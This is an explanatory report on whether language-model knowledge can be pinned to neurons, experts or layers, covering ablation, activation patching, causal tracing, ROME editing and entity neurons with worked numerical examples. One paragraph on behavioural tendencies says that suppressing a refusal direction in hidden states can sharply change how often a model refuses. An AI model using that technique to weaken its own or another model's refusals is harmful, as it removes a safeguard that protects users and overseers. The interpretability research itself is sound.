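# Can a language model's knowledge be pinned to identifiable components? Neurons, experts and latent clusters

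## What it means to say where a model keeps its knowledge

Knowledge localisation is the claim that a fact, skill or tendency of a language model depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. The term also refers to the search for that part. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it stores what it retains from its training data in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No one decides which parameters will hold which knowledge. Researchers who want to correct an outdated fact, remove dangerous know-how or check how a model is disposed to behave would therefore like to know which parameters matter, but they disagree about whether a small set can be identified. Many studies link factual knowledge to one type of component, the feed-forward layer. However, *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual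 Inconsistency* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the circuits that handle a fact typically extend over many layers, and that the methods for tracing them often lack precision.

### Inside a transformer

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as two additions:

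h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", only attention can bring information about the tower into the hidden state of the final "of". Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector.

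Since layers only ever add, the last hidden state is a sum: the token's starting vector, plus one term from every attention layer and one from every feed-forward layer along the way. This is a large part of why localisation looks feasible at all. An experimenter can point at a term and ask what the answer would have been without it. (The sum is less tidy than it looks, because each component computes its term from everything that earlier components have added. Take out an early term and the later ones change too.)

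Asking where a model keeps a fact can be a question about its parameters or its activations. The parameters are fixed once training ends and are the same for every text. Activations, such as hidden states and neuron values, are computed afresh for each input and last only until the run ends. A fact that a model can produce today and again next week must in some way be in the parameters, but an experimenter who watches the model produce it sees activations.

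### Layers divided into experts

In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. The designers of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replace the feed-forward layer with many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and add a router, a small learned map that scores the experts for each token. Only the k highest-scoring experts run. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight:

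output = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), with i running over the top k experts

Take a layer with four experts, two of them active, and suppose the router turns a token's hidden state into the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Experts 1 and 3 run. Some models then rescale the surviving weights so that they sum to one; *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes this step for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. Here the rescaled weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If expert 1 outputs the vector (4, 0) and expert 3 outputs (0, 8), the layer adds

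0.625 × (4, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 8) = (2.5, 3)

to the hidden state. Experts 2 and 4 add nothing and cost nothing, which is the commercial point of the design. Expert 3 has the smaller weight but contributes the larger vector, so a routing weight on its own is a poor measure of what an expert did. The very next token may go to experts 2 and 3.

Real layers are much bigger. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is used in much of the research on experts, has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in all. For each token, the model chooses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, which it can do in about 1.4 × 10¹² ways, and it makes a new choice in every layer.

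*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) argues for designing models with many possible combinations of experts. A layer of 16 experts with two active allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the resulting 64 takes the same amount of computation but allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. According to the paper, this flexibility lets the model acquire knowledge in a more targeted way, which should make the experts more specialised. But one could also conclude the opposite, because the more the combination matters, the less any single expert needs to represent on its own.

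The trend has continued in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 512 experts per layer and runs 11 of them, or about 2.1%, compared with 6.25% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). One of the 11 is a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of routing. Qwen3 had dropped shared experts (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), and Qwen3.5 brought them back. This matters a little for localisation, because an expert that is always active can hold general knowledge that no routing pattern would reveal. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) uses the specification of a frontier-scale model with 92 layers of 896 experts each, 82,432 in total, and 16 active per layer.

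### The mixture of experts of 1991

The word "expert" is older than the transformer, and it suggests more than the modern component delivers. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to cure a problem of single networks: when one network learns several subtasks, progress on one disturbs the others. They built a system of several complete small networks, all of which received the same input, and a gating network that gave each of them a probability. A selector then picked one expert, and that expert had to supply the entire answer. As a formula:

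p(y|x) = Σ gᵢ(x) pᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the input and y the answer, gᵢ(x) is the probability that the gate chooses expert i, and pᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives to that answer. The index i is a hidden variable. The training data contain inputs and correct answers but no label that would tell which expert a case belongs to, so training has to infer it. It does so by giving each expert credit for a case:

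rᵢ = gᵢ(x) pᵢ(y|x) / Σ gⱼ(x) pⱼ(y|x), where j runs over all experts

Suppose the gate gives two experts a weight of 0.5 each, and the correct answer has probability 0.8 under expert A and 0.2 under expert B. Then A gets a credit of 0.8 and B gets 0.2, and training scales the correction to each expert by its credit. Training also shifts the gate towards A for similar inputs. Small early advantages grow, and the inputs fall into clusters, one for each expert that stays in use. This is a clustering procedure with a whole network in place of each cluster's centre. Xu, Jordan and Hinton, in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, therefore trained a version of it with the EM algorithm, the standard tool for models with hidden variables. EM alternates between estimating the credits and refitting the experts.

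Jacobs and colleagues tested their mixtures of experts on recordings of 75 speakers, with each vowel reduced to two resonance frequencies. The task was to distinguish four vowels that form two overlapping pairs. Each expert could draw only one straight line through the data. Training with four or eight experts always ended with two or three in use and the rest at a probability of practically zero, and different experts handled different pairs. The mixtures reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size (1,124 against 2,209 for the smaller models), with the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. A recent replication, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, again found a clean division, between front and back vowels, but did not find the saving in training time.

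Jacobs and colleagues call the experts in this system local in two senses: each expert's weights are decoupled from those of the others, and each expert tends to serve a small region of the input space. But Nowlan and Hinton (1990) reported in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the way the task splits depends strongly on what input the gating network receives, so the division does not reflect the vowels alone.

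Less of this carries over to a modern MoE model than the shared name suggests. A modern router chooses experts for every token in every layer, whereas the 1991 gate chose once per case. Each modern expert produces a vector that the layer adds to a hidden state for other components to process, rather than producing an answer as a 1991 expert did. The most important difference is that a modern MoE layer combines its experts' outputs in a weighted sum, although the top-k rule limits the sum to a few terms. Jacobs and colleagues considered combining outputs this way and rejected it because it does not encourage localisation. In a weighted sum, each expert has to correct whatever error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the task of all the rest, and many experts end up sharing each case. No expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B could answer a question about Paris by itself. Some experts might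 still matter far more than others for that question, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it, so we would need experiments to find out.

### Three senses of "localised"

Experiments on localisation measure different things, depending on which of three senses of the word researchers mean. Much of the disagreement in the field comes from treating these senses as one.

Knowledge is localised in representation if someone can read it from a few units. For example, an experimenter might record the values of fifty neurons, train a simple classifier (a probe) on them, and find that it predicts which country a city belongs to, even for cities it was not trained on. Knowledge is causally localised if changing the values of a few units while the model runs changes the answer in a specific, predictable way. It is localised for editing if changing a small region of the parameters makes the model give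 a new answer, including when the question is reworded, without affecting unrelated facts.

Probing, damaging and editing a model need not locate a fact in the same place. A probe can pick up information that later layers never use. Damage to an early layer can wipe out a fact even if that layer holds nothing specific to it. A successful edit constrains the location least, because changed parameters can take effect anywhere between question and answer. An edit in a late layer might replace "Paris" with "Rome" just before the output and leave the original association intact in earlier layers.

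*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such methods, shows that the layer identified for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. It uses causal tracing, which damages a run and then restores one part at a time to see which restoration brings the answer back. The trace put "Paris" at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording the prompt about the Space Needle and Seattle moved the layer from 18 to 14. These are a few illustrations and not a statistical test, but they make it harder to assign a fact to a single layer. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that the layer where edits succeed best is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies.

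### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation, one of the two basic operations behind causal claims, switches a component off. The crude way is to set its output to zero, but the rest of the network may never have received that value in training. In that case, some of the damage comes from giving later layers an unfamiliar input rather than from losing information. A gentler way is to replace the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps it at its usual level and removes only what was specific to the current input.

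Activation patching copies values from one run into another. Let the clean run be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted run the same sentence about the Colosseum. As a measure, take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and suppose this comes to 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted one. Now repeat the corrupted run, but at one layer and one token overwrite the hidden state with its value from the clean run. If the measure rises to 2.5, the patch has recovered

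(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

of the difference. Barez and colleagues point out that this fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0 in practice, and that it becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ to begin with. An experimenter can also patch in the other direction and copy corrupted values into the clean run, which asks whether the answer survives without the original ones.

What patching finds depends on which two runs are compared. Both sentences above call for a city, so any component that contributes "the answer is a city" has much the same value in both, and patching will miss it. Comparing against a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's height would reveal other components. An experimenter who reports "the place where the model stores Paris" has usually found the place that distinguishes Paris from one alternative.

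### What a claim of localisation has to show

Barez and colleagues define three scores for a set of components S and a behaviour B, where B is a set of prompts with a performance measure. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when S is ablated. Sufficiency is the share that remains when reference values replace the activations of everything outside S. Specificity is the effect of ablating S on B, divided by the sum of its effects on B and on a set of control behaviours.

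The same components can score very differently on necessity, sufficiency and specificity. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about capital cities, and someone proposes that ten experts store that knowledge. With the ten ablated, the model gets 20 right, so necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. With only the ten intact, it gets 8 right, so sufficiency is 8/80 = 0.1. Ablating the ten also reduces the number of correct answers by 45 out of 100 in arithmetic and by another 45 in grammar, compared with 60 on capitals, so specificity is 60/150 = 0.4. The ten experts plainly matter for questions about capitals, but the claim that they contain that knowledge would be wrong, or at least unsupported.

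Low necessity is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information along several routes. Ablating one of them may then change nothing, and an experimenter who runs only that test will wrongly conclude that the component was irrelevant. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, a set of connected components behind some behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

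These scores mean little without a budget, or stated number of units, because the whole network is perfectly necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A claim becomes interesting only as the set of units shrinks. It must also state the kind of unit, because units differ greatly in size. Ten experts are 0.16% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and one layer is about 2% of its layers, but neither percentage can be compared with "ten neurons", which are a much smaller part of the network.

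A claim also needs a random control, which in the protocol of Barez and colleagues means ablating randomly chosen components of the same number and kind. Removing any ten experts does some harm. If removing ten random ones lowered the score on capitals from 80 to 30, there would be little reason to single out the proposed ten. (In an MoE model, the router should ideally also pick the random experts about as often as the proposed ones, because removing an expert that it hardly ever picks will seldom have a visible effect.) The same caution applies to whole types of component, because it is unsurprising to find most of the knowledge where most of the parameters are. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* suggests that studies keep finding knowledge in feed-forward layers probably because those layers have so much parameter capacity.

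### Facts, skills and tendencies

So far, this report has used "knowledge" to mean rather different things. A fact connects a subject with an attribute, such as the Eiffel Tower with Paris. It has a right answer and can be worded in many ways, and a precise intervention should leave thousands of neighbouring facts unchanged. Anyone who claims to have located a fact has to test several wordings, because the location traced for the Eiffel Tower fact changed with the wording.

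A skill is a procedure that works on material the model has never seen. The best understood example is continuing a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, the model predicts C, whatever A, B and C are. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a small two-layer model that has attention but no feed-forward layers. One attention head adds information about each token to the hidden state at the next position, so the hidden state at C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, another head attends to the position with that information and copies C forward. Ablating heads of this second kind damages the behaviour, as expected if this account is right. The skill therefore has a known mechanism in identifiable components, even though none of them stores a fact. In larger models, the same skill involves more components and the mechanism is less clear-cut.

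Behavioural tendencies concern which of several possible responses a model gives, and the usual example is refusing a request. To locate refusal, researchers average the hidden states over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts it answers. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding or suppressing this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses, which is good causal evidence that it affects refusal. But a direction is a pattern across all the dimensions of a hidden state, and it need not correspond to any single neuron or expert. Networks can represent more such directions than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Barez and colleagues add that one effective direction for refusal may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

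A success with one of these kinds is weak evidence about the others. It's easy to choose unaffected behaviours as controls when studying a single fact, but hard when studying a tendency such as caution, which can affect nearly every answer.

### Mixture in behaviour, division in structure

Everything above the level of components can also be studied from inputs and outputs alone. Some researchers group a model's behaviour into clusters and explain the clusters by unobserved skills, concepts or characters. The 1991 formula, p(y|x) = Σ gᵢ(x) pᵢ(y|x), then describes what the model does, with i now standing for a skill or a character.

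The formula can describe any model. If we sort a model's possible inputs into groups by any rule, such as their first letter, set gᵢ(x) to 1 for the group that contains x and to 0 for the others, and let every pᵢ be the complete model, the equation holds exactly. That doesn't mean the model has 26 parts. A mixture is more informative when its components are simpler than the model and predict behaviour on inputs not used to fit it, but it still describes only behaviour. Showing that it reflects the model's structure requires finding a small set of units whose removal eliminates what one cluster has in common and leaves the rest intact, and showing that removing the same number of random units doesn't have this effect.

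A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is built with separate parts, and its router sends each token to only some of them, but a single fact or skill may still be spread across several parts. A dense model could behave much like a mixture of experts even though it has no such parts. For each kind of unit, it is an open question whether the clusters seen in a model's behaviour match anything in how the model was built.

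## Facts in feed-forward layers and single neurons

The neuron is the smallest component to which researchers have tried to pin a fact. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave them a reason to try by pointing out that a feed-forward layer does nearly the same arithmetic as a key-value memory. This older design compares a query with a list of keys and returns a blend of the values attached to those keys.

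### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Leaving out some constants, the layer adds this to the hidden state:

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ, with i running over all neurons in the layer

Here x is the hidden state that enters the layer. The key kᵢ is the list of weights leading into neuron i, and the value vᵢ is the list leading out of it. The dot product x · kᵢ is large if the hidden state points in the same direction as the key. f is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron therefore responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds the fixed vector vᵢ in proportion to its response.

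Suppose a hidden state has only four entries. The first two measure how strongly the text so far points to the Eiffel Tower and to the Colosseum, and the last two raise the eventual scores of "Paris" and "Rome". (Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and none of them comes with a label.) After "Eiffel Tower" the hidden state is x = (2, 1, 0, 0), and the layer has three neurons:

| Neuron | Key | Value | f(x · k) | Adds |
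|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 3, 3) |

The layer adds (0, 0, 7, 3), so "Paris" beats "Rome" by 7 to 3. Setting neuron 1 to zero makes the scores 3 and 3, so the layer still promotes both cities but no longer favours the right one. Doubling neuron 1 makes them 11 and 3. In this toy layer, neuron 1 could fairly be said to hold the fact, although neuron 3 supplies almost half of the score for "Paris".

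Geva and colleagues looked for such neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, an early sign that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. Very few of the published examples are facts that give an attribute of a subject.

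The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest passage. It almost never was in the lower ten layers, and in the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but more than 96% of neurons still showed no match. A layer's output also rarely comes from one neuron. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. The key-value formula is algebraically exact, and it allows for one neuron storing one fact but does not imply it.

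The formula needs a small change for current models. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) explains that in Llama and Mistral, two separate keys feed each neuron, and the layer multiplies their results. When the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its value vector. The output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and researchers continue to start from this description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

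### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored the neurons at the position of the blank with a method called integrated gradients:

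score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The neuron's normal value on this prompt is w̄. P(w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the value w, and P′ is the slope of P. In practice the method raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the effect of each step. Measuring the slope only at the normal value could understate the neuron's effect, because the slope is almost zero once the neuron has pushed the probability close to 1.

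Integrating a slope gives the total change, so the score, as the formula is written, is P(w̄) − P(0), the effect of ablating that one neuron. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.42 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.18.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded those that did not recur across wordings of the same fact, assuming this would remove neurons for syntax or particular words. Across 27,738 facts, an average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained. The researchers had adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the 4.13 figure does not show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

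Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them increased it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons picked only for their high values changed it by less than 2%. The selection method partly guarantees the effect of zeroing, since the score picks neurons for that effect. Better evidence comes from sentences that Dai and colleagues collected from the web. The neurons had an average value of 0.485 in sentences that mention both the subject and the (masked) answer, against 0.019 in sentences that mention only the subject. For Ireland, the neurons were most active in sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and least active in sentences that mentioned both names without stating this. The neurons were also fairly specific to each fact. Two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts about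 different relations shared 0.09.

Editing worked less well. To overwrite a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the value vectors of its neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same operation on random neurons gave 4.7% and 0%. So these neurons influence the answer, but editing them failed to produce the intended one for about two thirds of the facts.

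Erasing a whole relation worked better. Zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among facts about places of birth roughly doubled the perplexity on such facts, from 1,450 to 2,996. (Perplexity rises as a model gives the correct text a lower probability.) Perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. Erasing places of work affected other relations more, raising perplexity by 10.1% on them and by 141.2% on the erased relation.

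### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that continues text as current models do. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that compares three runs and uses noise in place of a second subject.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a probability of, say, 0.30. In the corrupted run, the experimenters add strong random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.05. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one layer and one token, and the computation continues from there. If the probability recovers to 0.17, that hidden state has an indirect effect of 0.12, out of a total effect of 0.25.

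Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. The strong effect at this token was a new finding. Strong effects just before the answer were expected, because states there are about to become the output. Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at once at the subject's last token, which recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for ten attention layers.

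To check which path the restored information takes, they again restored clean hidden states at the subject's last token, this time holding the feed-forward layers there at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had no effect, so their influence must normally pass through the feed-forward layers above them. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead did not remove the effect.

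From this, Meng and colleagues concluded that the model's middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any given fact equally well.

This location differs from that of the knowledge neurons, most of which were in BERT's top layers. But the two groups looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues examined the blank, where the model is about to produce the answer, whereas the effect in GPT-2 XL appeared where the model processes the subject. Both findings could be correct for the part of the process they cover.

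### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues tested their account by developing Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. They treat the values of all the layer's neurons together as a single key k, and the layer's output Wk as the value. Geva and colleagues instead treat each neuron as having its own key.

Suppose the edit should move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first records the neuron values at the last token of "Space Needle" after many short random lead-ins and averages them, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a vector v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Finally, it changes the matrix so that k\* leads to v\*:

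Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. C measures how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along patterns that are common in ordinary text.

A layer with two neurons and two outputs illustrates the effect. In this example, C is the identity matrix and W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The key k\* = (1, 1) gives the output (2, 1), and we want (0, 3). The gap is (−2, 2) and k\*ᵀk\* is 2, so Λ = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 2). Now k\* gives (0, 3). A key at right angles to it, (1, −1), still gives (2, −1). But the key (1, 0), which overlaps with k\*, used to give (2, 0) and now gives (1, 1). Although the edit changes only one matrix, it affects every subject whose key resembles the edited one.

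On a standard test with 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after editing with ROME. This is weak evidence for the theory, because ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues relied more on CounterFact, a harder test in which the edits are false statements that the model would not have met in training. They report that ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and did not change answers about other subjects, while each rival method failed at one or the other.

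### Does tracing find the best place to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether a successful edit in a layer picked out by tracing confirms that the fact was there. They used GPT-J, in which ROME edits layer 6 by default because of tracing results averaged over many facts. For individual facts from CounterFact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer, edited the fact in that layer, and compared the two results. If tracing shows where a fact is, edits should succeed more often where the tracing effect is strong.

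Hase and colleagues found that, for ordinary overwriting, the strength of the causal tracing effect at a layer was not a useful guide to which layer to edit. The layer's number predicted editing success far better. They then designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to restore the original answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing had some predictive value in this task, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

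This result shows that a strong trace does not predict a good editing site. Successful edits also no longer support the storage account, because they work equally well where the trace is weak. The tracing measurements remain valid. Restoring the subject's hidden state in the middle layers does recover answers, so the method can still be used to find which activations carry the information during a run.

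The objection also does less damage to Meng and colleagues' hypothesis than it might seem. They conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, and if so, no fact should have a best layer. But the hypothesis then ties facts only to a wide band of layers, not to specific locations within it.

### Are they neurons for knowledge?

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether these methods find anything specific to facts. They applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun, and found neurons for those too. In BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, changing such neurons usually shifted the probabilities without changing which word was most probable. This is consistent with the original figures, since a 29% fall takes an answer's probability from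 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still be higher than that of any other word.

They also found that ROME's edits often failed to extend to synonyms or to the reverse of a relation. For example, if an edit changes a country's capital, a model that has really learned the new fact should also name that country when asked what the new city is the capital of.

Because the method also finds neurons for grammar, finding neurons with it does not establish that the model stores its knowledge in them. The method finds neurons that influence the choice of a word, whatever the reason. That influence is real, and the grammar result does not show that the neurons for Dublin are spurious, since a network could have both.

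Chen and colleagues measured this lack of specificity in Llama-2-7B by adapting the knowledge-neuron method to multiple-choice questions from six school subjects. They divided the average change in probability on the questions used to select the neurons by the average change on questions from unrelated fields. For the adapted method, the ratio was 1.0 whether they boosted or suppressed the neurons, so on average the neurons affected unrelated questions as much as the ones they were selected for. On factual questions in six languages, the ratios were higher, at 6.7 for boosting and 1.8 for suppression.

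Chen and colleagues then gave less weight to neurons that recurred across many questions and removed those tied to common words or to option letters such as "A" and "B". With about 13 neurons per question, the ratios for school subjects rose to 4.4 and 5.6, so the selection method had caused at least part of the problem. Some neurons do matter more for one subject than for others, but ranking neurons only by their effect on the answer also selects those that just help produce an option letter.

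### Neurons for people, places and things

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) returned to single neurons in models newer than BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), this time looking for neurons that respond to a person, place or thing regardless of what the text says about it. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

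They gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each value as z, its distance from the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts, in standard deviations. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score S is higher for neurons that respond strongly and steadily across prompts. A neuron with z = 9 on one prompt and 11 on another has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so S = 100. A neuron with z = 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so S = 12.5.

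For 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Some neuron always ranks first, so this result alone does not show that the top-ranked neuron matters.

Yona and colleagues ran two causal tests. In one, they suppressed a neuron by multiplying its value by increasingly negative numbers, down to −3. Suppressing the neuron they had found for Barack Obama cut the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 (65.5%) had an effect of this kind without making the model's output collapse. However, multiplying by −3 is harsher than ablation, because it adds a vector three times as large as the usual one in the opposite direction. The test therefore shows that changing the neuron can sharply reduce recall, but not how much recall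 would fall if the neuron were merely off.

In the activation experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in each question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average hidden state of many entities, and set one neuron to a high value. They used the 109 questions for which a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when the question contained the real name. The model recovered the answer in 63.3% of cases when they activated the correct entity's neuron, and in 1.8% both when they activated another entity's neuron and when they activated none. They acknowledge that they chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may inflate the result.

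The share of entities that passed both tests depends heavily on the model. The counts below allow up to five neurons per entity in the activation test, although in Qwen2.5-7B one neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 entities.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation | Share of the 200 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
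| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In Qwen3-8B, a slightly different filter left 42 of the 200 entities (21%). All 200 are popular, so the shares may not be as high for obscure ones.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an entity's neuron usually stayed the same when its name was written differently. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts. Ordinary instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. In the four models from other families, the same neuron came up for only 30–50% of name variants.

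Yona and colleagues interpret this stability as evidence that the neuron represents the entity itself, but some neurons in their list are shared by entities whose names end in the same word: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The method reads the neurons at the last token of the name, so some entity cells may respond to a word more than to the entity it names, although shared spelling cannot explain the result for "Paris" across scripts.

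Yona and colleagues describe an entity cell as a point of access to facts distributed over other parts of the network, so even a perfect one would not be the location of a fact. Suppressing Obama's cell stops the model from recalling either his spouse or his birthplace.

### Specialisation across model generations

Whether newer models keep related knowledge in fewer places is a question for comparisons across many models. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, compared 20 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions on each of 525 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, they ranked a model's neurons by how much their average values differed between the topic's questions and 50 questions on other topics. They then switched off the top 10% to 50% of neurons in every layer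 after the fifth and computed

specialisation = |accuracy on other topics after − accuracy on the topic after| / accuracy before

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before the operation. If it afterwards answers 70% correctly on other topics and 58% on the chosen one, its specialisation is (0.70 − 0.58)/0.80 = 0.15.

Across the 20 models, specialisation had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the questions. Within the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, the more advanced models showed a larger gap between the topic and other topics. The score also rose with model size, from 0.019 for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 0.184 for the 14B version. In intermediate training versions of OLMo-2-7B, specialisation stayed below 0.1 for the first 510,000 steps and emerged only after accuracy had begun to improve. Popular topics had higher scores than obscure ones.

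Part of the correlation with accuracy probably comes from how the score is calculated. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that starts at 40% can lose only 15 points before it is guessing, which limits its score to about 0.38 (15/40). A model that starts at 80% can lose 55 points, so its score could reach 0.69 (55/80). Hong and colleagues also used the same questions to choose the neurons and to measure the damage, so some of the chosen neurons may reflect the wording of those questions.

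To test whether specialisation causes better performance, they trained models further on texts about ten of the topics. When they changed only the value vectors of the neurons most active on a topic, the accuracy of Qwen2-7B rose from 0.72 to 0.77. Training the same number of random value vectors gave 0.71, and training all the value vectors gave 0.73. The results fit their claim, but the 0.04 advantage over training all the value vectors is weak evidence, because the test covered ten topics and the reported spreads around these averages were 0.1 to 0.3.

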